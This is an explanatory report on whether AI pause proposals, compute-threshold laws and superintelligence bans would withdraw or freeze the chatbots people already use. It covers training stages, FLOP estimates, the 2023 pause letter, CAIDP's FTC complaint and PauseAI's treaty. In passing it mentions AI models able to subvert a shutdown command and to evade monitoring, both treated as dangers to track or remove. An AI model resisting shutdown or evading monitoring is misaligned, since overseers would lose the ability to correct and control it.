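# Would AI pause and compute-threshold proposals affect the chatbots people already use?

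## Which part of a chatbot would each kind of proposal stop?

An AI chatbot is an online service that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work in much the same way. Each runs on a model, a program that a company has trained on very large amounts of text, images and other data. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed slowing or stopping work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some proposals call for a pause, a temporary stop to some AI activity, usually training above a stated level. Some set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. Others would ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

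Whether a rule would take away a chatbot people already use depends on which part of the chatbot it stops. This is because the parts are made at different times, and some need no further work once finished.

### How companies make a chatbot and keep it running

A model consists of large sets of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Training sets the weights. In OpenAI's example, the model has to complete the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, it picks the next word more or less at random. Its weights change slightly as it processes more text, until it predicts "right" or "around" as a likely next word. A training run is the whole computation that produces a set of weights.

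The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to train a model on billions or trillions of examples. Most pause proposals target this large training run. In post-training, developers make the model more useful, capable or safe by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones, or by training it on specialist material such as radiological images. This takes less computation than pre-training but much more human labor.

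In the fourth stage, developers build a product by combining one or more models with a chat window, web access, filters against harmful content and links to other applications. In the fifth, deployment, they make the product available to users, either directly or through an interface that other companies use to build their own products. (The EU legal term is "placing a model on the market".) In the last stage, developers monitor the system's performance and update it, often by fine-tuning it, which is a small amount of further post-training, or by connecting it to databases of recent facts. These updates can keep a model current without repeating the pre-training.

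Answering users is separate from training. Engineers call it inference, and it means running the finished model in a data center on whatever the user has typed. Because inference uses weights that already exist, a company that stopped all training could keep offering its chatbot as long as it had the stored weights, chips, electricity and staff.

The product and the model are also different things. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models of different sizes. The app keeps its name when its models change. According to 9to5Mac, a news site about Apple products, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several other models as ChatGPT's default on August 7, 2025, followed by GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, and later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-6 Astra. iPhone users who reached ChatGPT through Siri moved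 from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with a new version of Apple's operating system. OpenAI updates the app on a separate schedule. In its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the entries for September 10 announce a tool for analyzing business data and connections to the file-storage services Box, Dropbox and SharePoint.

### The main proposals

In order of date, these are the texts that matter most for existing chatbots:

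- In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the "training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", a sentence that the sponsors of a later bill quoted in their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).
- The EU's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, are laws and not just proposals, and they place duties on developers of models above a compute threshold.
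- The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed, in a version dated October 2024, a treaty that would allow training beyond the level of GPT-4 only where developers can guarantee safety.
- In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill under which developers of the most advanced systems would have to disclose detailed information to a federal evaluation program before deployment, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes.
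- In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with many other signatories, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.
- In November 2025 MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt, published a draft treaty that would cap the size of training runs worldwide.
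- In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.
- In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence for good and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has set safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press.

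Britain also has a superintelligence bill. ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, wrote in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that the bill would prohibit developing superintelligence and "monitor and restrict the precursors". The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

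### Five points at which a rule can act

A rule can stop a company from starting a training run, training an existing model further, releasing a model, running a model that has already been released, or building or using AI chips. For the table, each rule is assumed to apply at only one of these points and to stay in force for a year.

| What the rule stops | What a user notices on the first day | What a user notices after a year |
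|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Nothing | No new generation of models, apart from any that had finished training; the app and the existing models still improve |
| Further training of an existing model | Nothing | The same faults as a year ago; newer facts only through web search |
| Releasing a model | Nothing, unless a launch was due | Upgrades come late or not at all |
| Running a released model | The model no longer answers; the app switches to a permitted model or closes | No change, unless a permitted replacement has appeared |
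| Building or using chips | Nothing, if the rule covers only new construction; slow or failed answers, if it covers chips in use | Tighter limits, slower answers or higher prices, if demand outgrows supply |

Most of the proposals that followed the 2023 letter start with training runs, which few companies can attempt because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. PauseAI also argues that the concentrated supply chain for AI chips makes oversight possible. A rule at this stage would affect users least, because it would leave finished models in place and might not even stop chatbots from improving. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. Developers can also use a large model's outputs to train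 a smaller and cheaper one, which is called distillation. Because distillation needs an existing "teacher" model, it cannot by itself surpass the best one available, but it could keep making good models cheaper during a pause on large runs.

Much of that would end if the rule also covered further training. So would many repairs, since fine-tuning is one of the main ways developers correct problems that show up in use. This can make a bill contradict itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September 2026, calls for the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Removing a capability may well take more training, which a pause on development would have to allow.

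Rules on release let a company develop a model but restrict offering it to the public. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill works this way. In the same week as the 2023 letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, also took this approach when it asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases. It can be hard to define a release. GPT-5.1 arrived three months after GPT-5 under nearly the same name, and a regulator could treat it as a new model that needs approval or as maintenance of an old one. Launches also happen in steps. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Astra* that selected organizations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it in the following days. A company can also deploy a model to its own staff, so a rule that covered only public release could leave employees using a model that customers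 never see.

A rule against running a model takes it away from users as soon as the rule applies. It would also disrupt products beyond the chatbot's own app, because a shop's customer service assistant may run on another company's model. In practice, the exception is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall them after release, so a ban could close the websites that host such a model while copies on private machines kept working.

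Chips are the least direct of the five targets. The moratorium in S. 4214 covers the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The definition in the bill text from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders includes equipment such as server racks as well as buildings. The moratorium would not switch off data centers that already answer questions, but it would limit how many more questions the industry could answer later. Newer "reasoning" systems, which work through a problem in steps before they reply, also use more computation per answer than their predecessors did. PauseAI's plan to track where chips are, in order to catch forbidden training runs, need not affect a chatbot at all. PauseAI also says that, in the long term, governments should consider limits on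 better hardware and on publishing methods that make existing models run better. Those limits would hold back some of the savings that make chatbots cheaper.

### Losing a chatbot, paying more for it, or missing the next one

These proposals could affect chatbot users in three different ways. Users could lose a service they already have. They could keep it but find it worse or more expensive, with slower answers, a lower daily limit, a higher subscription price or faults that nobody fixes. Or their chatbot could stay the same, but a better or cheaper one would not be released.

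Users can see a lost service or a price rise by comparing it with what they have now. The loss from a missing upgrade can only be estimated from forecasts, because nobody can observe the upgrade that would otherwise have come. That loss may still be large, since someone waiting for a model good enough to do a particular job isn't helped by keeping the old one.

A chatbot service can continue when the model behind it is replaced. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default, users kept the service but got a different model. OpenAI made that change by choice, but a government order against one model could have the same result if the company had a permitted model to replace it.

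### Why the verb and the date matter

Legislators choose among these outcomes mostly through the verbs they use, and "train" covers the least. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the letter did not imply a ban on "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market". People would have kept the chatbots they had in March 2023, though they might have waited longer for the next model.

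"Develop" is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report* counts deployment and later updates among the stages of development. On that reading, a pause on "advanced AI development" could stop regular updates to a chatbot already on sale, though most readers would take "develop" to mean making something new. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that statement does not settle which updates to which systems it would pause.

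"Deploy" can mean launching a model or keeping it available. A ban on deploying would stop a chatbot that launched last year only under the second meaning. The Sanders-Casar summary says that no one may "develop or deploy" superintelligent systems, which it defines more broadly than usual to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that definition, the meaning of "deploy" could determine whether a current chatbot stays available. The same bill also requires approval before advanced systems are deployed, which fits the first meaning better.

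"Operate" would clearly cover inference, because running inference is operating a model. "Possess" would also cover stored weights, including a copy of an open-weight model on someone's laptop. The Sanders-Casar summary doesn't use the word "possess", but it comes close to banning possession because it would have the new agency supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, which companies then couldn't keep.

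The effective date can reverse all of this. Suppose a law forbids deploying models above some threshold from January 1. If it covers only models released from that day on, users keep their current models but don't get new ones above the threshold. If it also covers models already available, users lose access to any that exceed the threshold. Lawmakers often use grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists from a new rule or giving it longer to comply. An exemption protects current users for as long as the company keeps the old model, whereas extra time only delays the possible loss.

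The effect on users also depends on when a rule ends. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. A pause of the minimum length would have ended well before the table's one-year mark, and users might have noticed only a late launch. The Sanders-Casar pause and the data center moratorium have no end date. The pause would last until a department that does not yet exist had written its rules, and the moratorium would last until Congress passed AI legislation that expressly lifted it.

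## Which chatbots in use today lie above the compute thresholds?

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, added up over a model's whole training. The three that matter most are 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty; 10^25, the line in the EU's AI Act; and 10^26, the line in California's SB 53. Each is ten times the one before. The leading chatbots almost certainly run on models above 10^24, and very probably on models above 10^25. Some of their models are above 10^26 and some are below, and outsiders often can't tell which.

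### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's individual weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to predict the next token. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights, for a total of about six.

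Meta has published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the 10^25 threshold and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those parameters.

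Most companies don't publish these figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses the formula where it can. Otherwise it works from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or from what a company has said about cost. If it has none of these, it compares the model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, with the scores of models whose compute it knows. When Epoch AI tried this last method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

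### Where the main models stand

Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 has 33 entries and runs to the middle of 2025. These are the ones that chatbot users are most likely to have met, with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B for comparison:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time | Above 10^25 |
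| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Company remarks about cost | Above 10^25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Probably above 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | Above 10^25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | Probably above 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Above 10^25, possibly above 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Either side of 10^26 |
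| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and company statements | Above 10^26 |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Likely size of the underlying model | Probably above 10^25 |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is above the 10^25 threshold by a factor of about two. This matters for the 2023 letter and PauseAI's treaty because both use GPT-4 as their yardstick. Every flagship model in the table is also above 10^25. The 10^26 threshold is much harder to apply from outside the companies, since an error of a factor of 2.2 in the estimate for GPT-4.5 would be enough to put the model on the other side of it.

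One app can include models both above and below a threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models (o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) are below 10^25, while the full-sized o1 and o3 are probably above it. ChatGPT combines models of different sizes, so an order against everything above 10^25 could remove the larger models and leave the app answering with smaller ones.

Far fewer chatbots would fall below a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The smallest Llama 3 model would, because training it took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took almost exactly 10^24. Both are far behind the models people use today in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

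There is less evidence about the models of late 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's early models each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke this pattern, and that following it would have taken 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone. OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is very likely above 10^25 FLOP, a level the company passed more than three years ago. But a newer or better model is not necessarily above 10^26.

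### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic gave the best evidence on this in December 2026. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The same post says Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

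The statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones could be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who estimates the size of AI models, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. Nesov thought Claude Opus 5.5 was probably above 10^26 too.

Nesov's reply also shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. The earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which the formula converts to 3 × 10^26. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov lowered the guess to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25. These two modest changes moved the estimate from three times the 10^26 threshold to below it, and both sets of numbers are guesses.

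The Claude models under 10^26 are probably above 10^25. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the line to 10^25, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said could bring more Claude models under regulation. McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 line had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing it had a downside for Anthropic. Anthropic has little obvious reason to understate its models' compute while arguing for a rule that would cover more of them, but outsiders can't check the figures.

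### Why a fixed line ages

Frontier models can stay below 10^26 because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers keep finding better training methods, data and model designs. Kaplan wrote that this progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it happens. No single benchmark works for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave every model a position on one scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relationship:

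capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes in the same way, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about six, reaching the same capability takes about a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier.

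At that rate, the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years. A result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. If GPT-4's level of performance took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, it would have taken only 10^24 by about the end of 2024. A company that had to stay under the lowest of the three thresholds could by now train a better model than GPT-4, which prompted the first calls for a pause.

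The factor of six is very uncertain. It falls to four if k comes from the Llama 2 models alone, and a tenfold saving then takes 20 months. It rises to 20 if k comes from Llama 3.1, and the saving then takes about nine months, though Ho and colleagues trust that figure less. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

The pace may also have risen since they wrote. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Some of that gain could come from larger training runs rather than better methods. But if methods were also improving twice as fast, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 36 a year, and a tenfold reduction would take under eight months.

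A fixed line therefore covers less and less of what lawmakers had in mind when they chose it, but it can also cover more and more models, because companies keep spending more on training. When California was debating SB 1047, an earlier AI bill, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model believed to be above 10^26. Grok-3 became the first in February 2025. Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, assuming that the compute of the largest run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Even for 2027, its scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 models, and Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to expect a number in the lower part of that range.

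These two trends lead to opposite advice, I think because the advice serves different purposes. Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time, which would keep the number of regulated models small. Anthropic wants the threshold lowered so that it keeps covering models of a given capability.

Lowering the threshold is the option that matters most for people using a chatbot today, because it can bring old models above the threshold. A finished model's training compute changes only if the company trains the model further, so a fixed threshold will not gradually reach it. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, which is below GPT-4's training compute, and to 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It would then cover old models that are much weaker than the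 ones it was meant for, unless the law exempted them.

### How well compute measures what a chatbot can do

The main argument for compute thresholds is that, with the same training methods, more compute reliably produces a better model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. A developer can also calculate compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, so a rule can apply before there is anything to test. Kaplan, despite the emphasis on algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

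It works much less well for comparing models from different companies or years. On the same scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22, although GPT-4.5 is estimated in the table to have used almost twice as much training compute. If those estimates are right, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the higher-scoring Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem during post-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives data Kaplan published on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The gap was larger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1,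 which had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5.

A threshold can account for reinforcement learning by counting all training compute, as Anthropic says its own figure does. The formula must then include the compute the model uses to generate its attempts before learning from them, which is about two operations per active parameter for every token. A threshold that counted only pre-training would miss the improvement from reinforcement learning. It could also push developers towards that method, which Kaplan thinks might be more dangerous, according to oaoage. Kaplan was warning about limits based on loss, but a limit on pre-training compute would create the same incentive.

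Computation at the time of use is harder to include. A reasoning model can produce thousands of tokens before it answers, and none of that computation is part of training. Epoch AI didn't try to infer the training compute of o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores, because the extra computation during use would have distorted the result.

By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token reply from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. Around 47 billion such replies would use as much computation as the model's training run. If each reply came with 30,000 tokens of reasoning, about 1.5 billion would use that much. A company could make its chatbot noticeably better by letting it reason for longer, without changing the model's position relative to any training threshold.

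Distillation causes a similar problem, because counting only the small model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train its larger teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. A law that did not count the teacher's compute could place a distilled chatbot below a threshold even if it performed as well as models above it.

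Anthropic proposes using several measures together and intends to track three: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Rules based on such measures could cover a chatbot that is below every compute threshold, including one already on sale. But they would depend on tests, which a regulator can run only once a model exists. Compute is more useful for deciding which training runs deserve attention in advance than for deciding which finished models people should stop using.

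## What did the 2023 pause letter and PauseAI ask of models already released?

The organizers of the 2023 letter did not ask anyone to withdraw a chatbot, and they soon confirmed this in writing. PauseAI offers a similar assurance, but its proposal also includes deployment rules with no start date. A regulator who applied those rules to models already on sale could remove some of the most popular ones. Two other groups targeted existing models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy complained to a US agency about GPT-4 the day after the letter came out, and the protest group Stop AI wants governments to destroy existing models.

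### The letter: six months without larger training runs

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has more than 31,000 signatures, called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on training, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

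The 2023 letter also asked labs to use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts and to make "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" more accurate, safe, transparent and robust. It added that its proposal "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and Fortune reported that companies could go on developing and refining existing systems. ChatGPT's users would have kept the service and could have expected it to improve.

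Making a model more accurate also makes it, in one sense, more powerful, which creates some tension in the letter. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further until it made fewer mistakes, the result would have been more capable than the GPT-4 of March 2023. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring power by the total computation in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold. This would allow such repairs if each run counts separately, since fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training. But if all of a model's training counts together, GPT-4 would have started at the limit and any repair would have pushed it over. The signatories clearly wanted repairs to continue, so counting each run separately fits the letter better.

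The FAQ's statement that people could keep using systems already on the market is the institute's own interpretation. According to its disclaimer, the FAQ does not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories, most of whom had no part in writing the letter. However, nothing in the letter contradicts that interpretation.

The shared safety rules might have mattered more to existing chatbots in the long run. The signatories wanted any system that followed them to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard GPT-4 might well have failed. But they meant the rules for the design and development of advanced AI, and in a footnote they compared the standard to a much milder international principle, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". They also asked for auditing, certification and liability for harm. Such laws could have placed new duties on chatbots already in use,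 but the institute expected them to take longer than six months.

### The complaint about GPT-4

*In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), a complaint that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on March 30, concerned GPT-4, which had already been on sale for about two weeks. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had released the model without any independent assessment and with full knowledge of its risks. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own documents, in which the company had described its safeguards as "limited" and "brittle".

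CAIDP wanted the FTC to find that the release broke Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI". Fortune (2023) reported that the halt was to last until safeguards were in place.

The effect on users would have depended on the word "further". It could cover only new versions, new customers and new products, such as the 11 plugins for travel, shopping and other services that OpenAI was about to offer, or it could also cover continuing the existing service. Reuters' *US advocacy group asks FTC to stop new OpenAI GPT releases* (2023) took the narrow view. *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023), from the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, described the request more broadly, as a halt to GPT-4's commercial deployment.

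The complaint better supports the narrow reading. In its summary, CAIDP asked the FTC to block "further commercial releases of GPT-4", and its list of requests includes independent assessment before "future deployment". CAIDP also wanted a public system for reporting incidents with GPT-4, which would have limited value if nobody could use the model. Under the broad reading, ChatGPT would probably have shut down completely for a time. CAIDP defined "GPT" as a whole family of models, and ChatGPT then also ran on an earlier GPT model, so OpenAI could not have switched its users to an older version.

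A finding that the release was illegal could have affected existing users even without a broad order, because OpenAI would have had difficulty continuing an illegal practice. The remedy would have depended on the grounds. If the problem was deception, OpenAI might have fixed it by changing what it told customers. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have had to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. OpenAI's defense would have included ChatGPT's usefulness to its users. The FTC left GPT-4 and ChatGPT on the market.

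### PauseAI's three tests for "more powerful than GPT-4"

PauseAI has revised its proposal several times. The PauseAI version of October 2024, which requires a guarantee of safety for training beyond GPT-4, counts a model as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

- It has more than 10^12 parameters (a trillion).
- Its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.
- Its developer or regulator can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

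A model counts if it exceeds either limit, even if it is well under the other. Llama 3.1 405B has less than half a trillion parameters, but Meta used almost four times 10^25 FLOP to train it. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4 also exceeds the compute limit, so it would itself count as "more powerful than GPT-4" under PauseAI's definition. PauseAI probably just wanted a round number, but a regulator who applied it literally would set the limit below GPT-4.

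The capability test covers models that the other two could miss. Because training methods keep improving, a company could surpass GPT-4 while staying well under the compute limit. But the test also covers small, cheap models. A company that wanted to replace an expensive flagship with a new, weaker model that still surpassed GPT-4 would need the same guarantee of safety as a company training the largest model in the world.

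PauseAI's version dated February 2025 no longer mentions GPT-4. It calls for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems" and replaces the earlier capability test with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Since OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, this limit hardly changed. The parameter and compute limits stayed the same.

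The wording of all these tests suits rules on training better than rules on use. A regulator needs an expected score only before a model exists, because anyone can measure the actual score of a finished model.

### The clauses on deployment

Two clauses in PauseAI's proposal apply after training. Under the first, a new international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would test models and approve their deployment. The second would allow deployment only if a model has no dangerous capabilities. Neither clause mentions GPT-4, a FLOP count or a starting date. The agency's power over training would cover only "new training runs" of models above a certain size (PauseAI's example is one billion parameters).

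Whether these clauses cover a chatbot already on sale depends on what PauseAI means by deployment. In PauseAI's *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, deployment is the step where a developer shares a trained model with the public, and usage is a separate, later step. One of its examples of a deployment rule is testing a model before release. In the February 2025 proposal, PauseAI labeled the clause on dangerous capabilities "Pre-deployment evaluation". So it seems to have had launches in mind. However, PauseAI also says deployment rules are meant to prevent dangerous models "from being available", which could include a chatbot that launched last year and is still available.

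If the agency did test existing models, the result would depend on its list of dangerous capabilities. PauseAI leaves that list to future standards, and its article on the four levels mentions hacking and creating bioweapons only as examples. Today's leading models are strong programmers, so a strict test for hacking could exclude them. Filters in the app might not prevent this, because the clause is about what a model is able to do, and a filter only blocks some requests. A company with a smaller, less capable model might still be able to run its chatbot on that.

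PauseAI also expects the list to change as AI improves, so a model that passed one year could fail the next. Its 2024 and 2025 texts do not give the agency the power to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale, and they do not exempt existing models. A government that adopted the proposal would have to decide both points.

### Runtime improvements and liability

In its long-term policies, PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of runtime improvements, which make a finished model faster, cheaper to run or more capable without new training. It says some of these improvements "could drastically change what can be done with existing models".

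The limit applies to publication, so OpenAI could still use methods its own researchers found. Smaller companies and people who run open-weight models would lose more because they depend more on published methods. Existing chatbots would keep working but might improve more slowly, and the gap between the largest companies and the rest could grow.

Daniel Tan objected in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that PauseAI had built its approach around larger training runs, while gains increasingly come from extra computation when a model is used. The publication clause only partly answers this. It would not stop a company that already knows how to make a model reason for longer, because that company needs chips rather than new research papers. This weakens the pause as a safety measure but benefits users.

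PauseAI also wants to make developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems. This could affect existing chatbots sooner than anything in the treaty. The clause has no compute threshold and no exemption for older models, so a company might face claims over a model it released years ago. It could respond by making its chatbot refuse more requests or by withdrawing an old model that was no longer worth the legal risk.

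### What "almost all" existing AI leaves out

PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it wants to ban only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems, and that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal". Most future models would stay legal too.

"Almost all" existing AI would still be legal even if governments banned all 33 models that Epoch AI lists at or above 10^25 FLOP, because a great many small models filter spam, recognize faces or recommend films. But the 33 include models that people have used in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the phrase is less reassuring for chatbot users than it sounds.

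If PauseAI wants to ban only development, finished models would stay legal whatever their size. The group writes in its FAQ that it does not consider current models an existential threat, which gives it little reason to demand their removal. But that statement answers a question about GPT-4, and today's models are much stronger, so PauseAI could apply the same principles to GPT-6 Astra and reach a different conclusion.

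### Freezing today's models or removing them

When the letter came out in 2023, GPT-4 was the newest model and almost no model was more powerful, so a ban on training more powerful models and a ban on deploying them would have had nearly the same effect on users. Every leading chatbot is now more powerful than GPT-4, so the two bans would have very different effects.

A ban on training would leave users with the models already released when it took effect. If governments had adopted PauseAI's treaty in October 2024, ChatGPT's users would have kept GPT-4o and the other models of that time. If governments adopted it now, users would keep GPT-6 Astra. The longer governments take to adopt the ban, the more capable the models users would keep, even though the proposed limit on training has not changed.

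PauseAI applies its GPT-4 threshold only to training. Its deployment rules depend on approval and dangerous capabilities, so a current chatbot could be far above the threshold and still legal, or lose its approval for an unrelated reason. PauseAI has not proposed a ban on deploying every model above the threshold, which would take users back to models weaker than GPT-4, which is more than three and a half years old.

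| PauseAI's rule | If it covers only what happens after adoption | If it also covers models already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of safety for training above the GPT-4 line | Today's chatbots stay; companies need the guarantee for new models | Today's chatbots still stay, because their training is over |
| Approval of deployments | New models wait for approval | Existing chatbots must pass or close |
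| No dangerous capabilities | Companies cannot release new models that have them | Companies must withdraw existing models that have them |
| Liability for users' crimes | Companies take more care with new models | Companies may restrict or withdraw old ones |

The left-hand column is the more natural reading. PauseAI presents its proposal as a pause on training, promises to ban only development, and argues in its article on the four levels that rules on deployment and use "do not offer much protection" against existential risks. The right-hand column is a possible reading only because the text has no clause exempting models released before the treaty.

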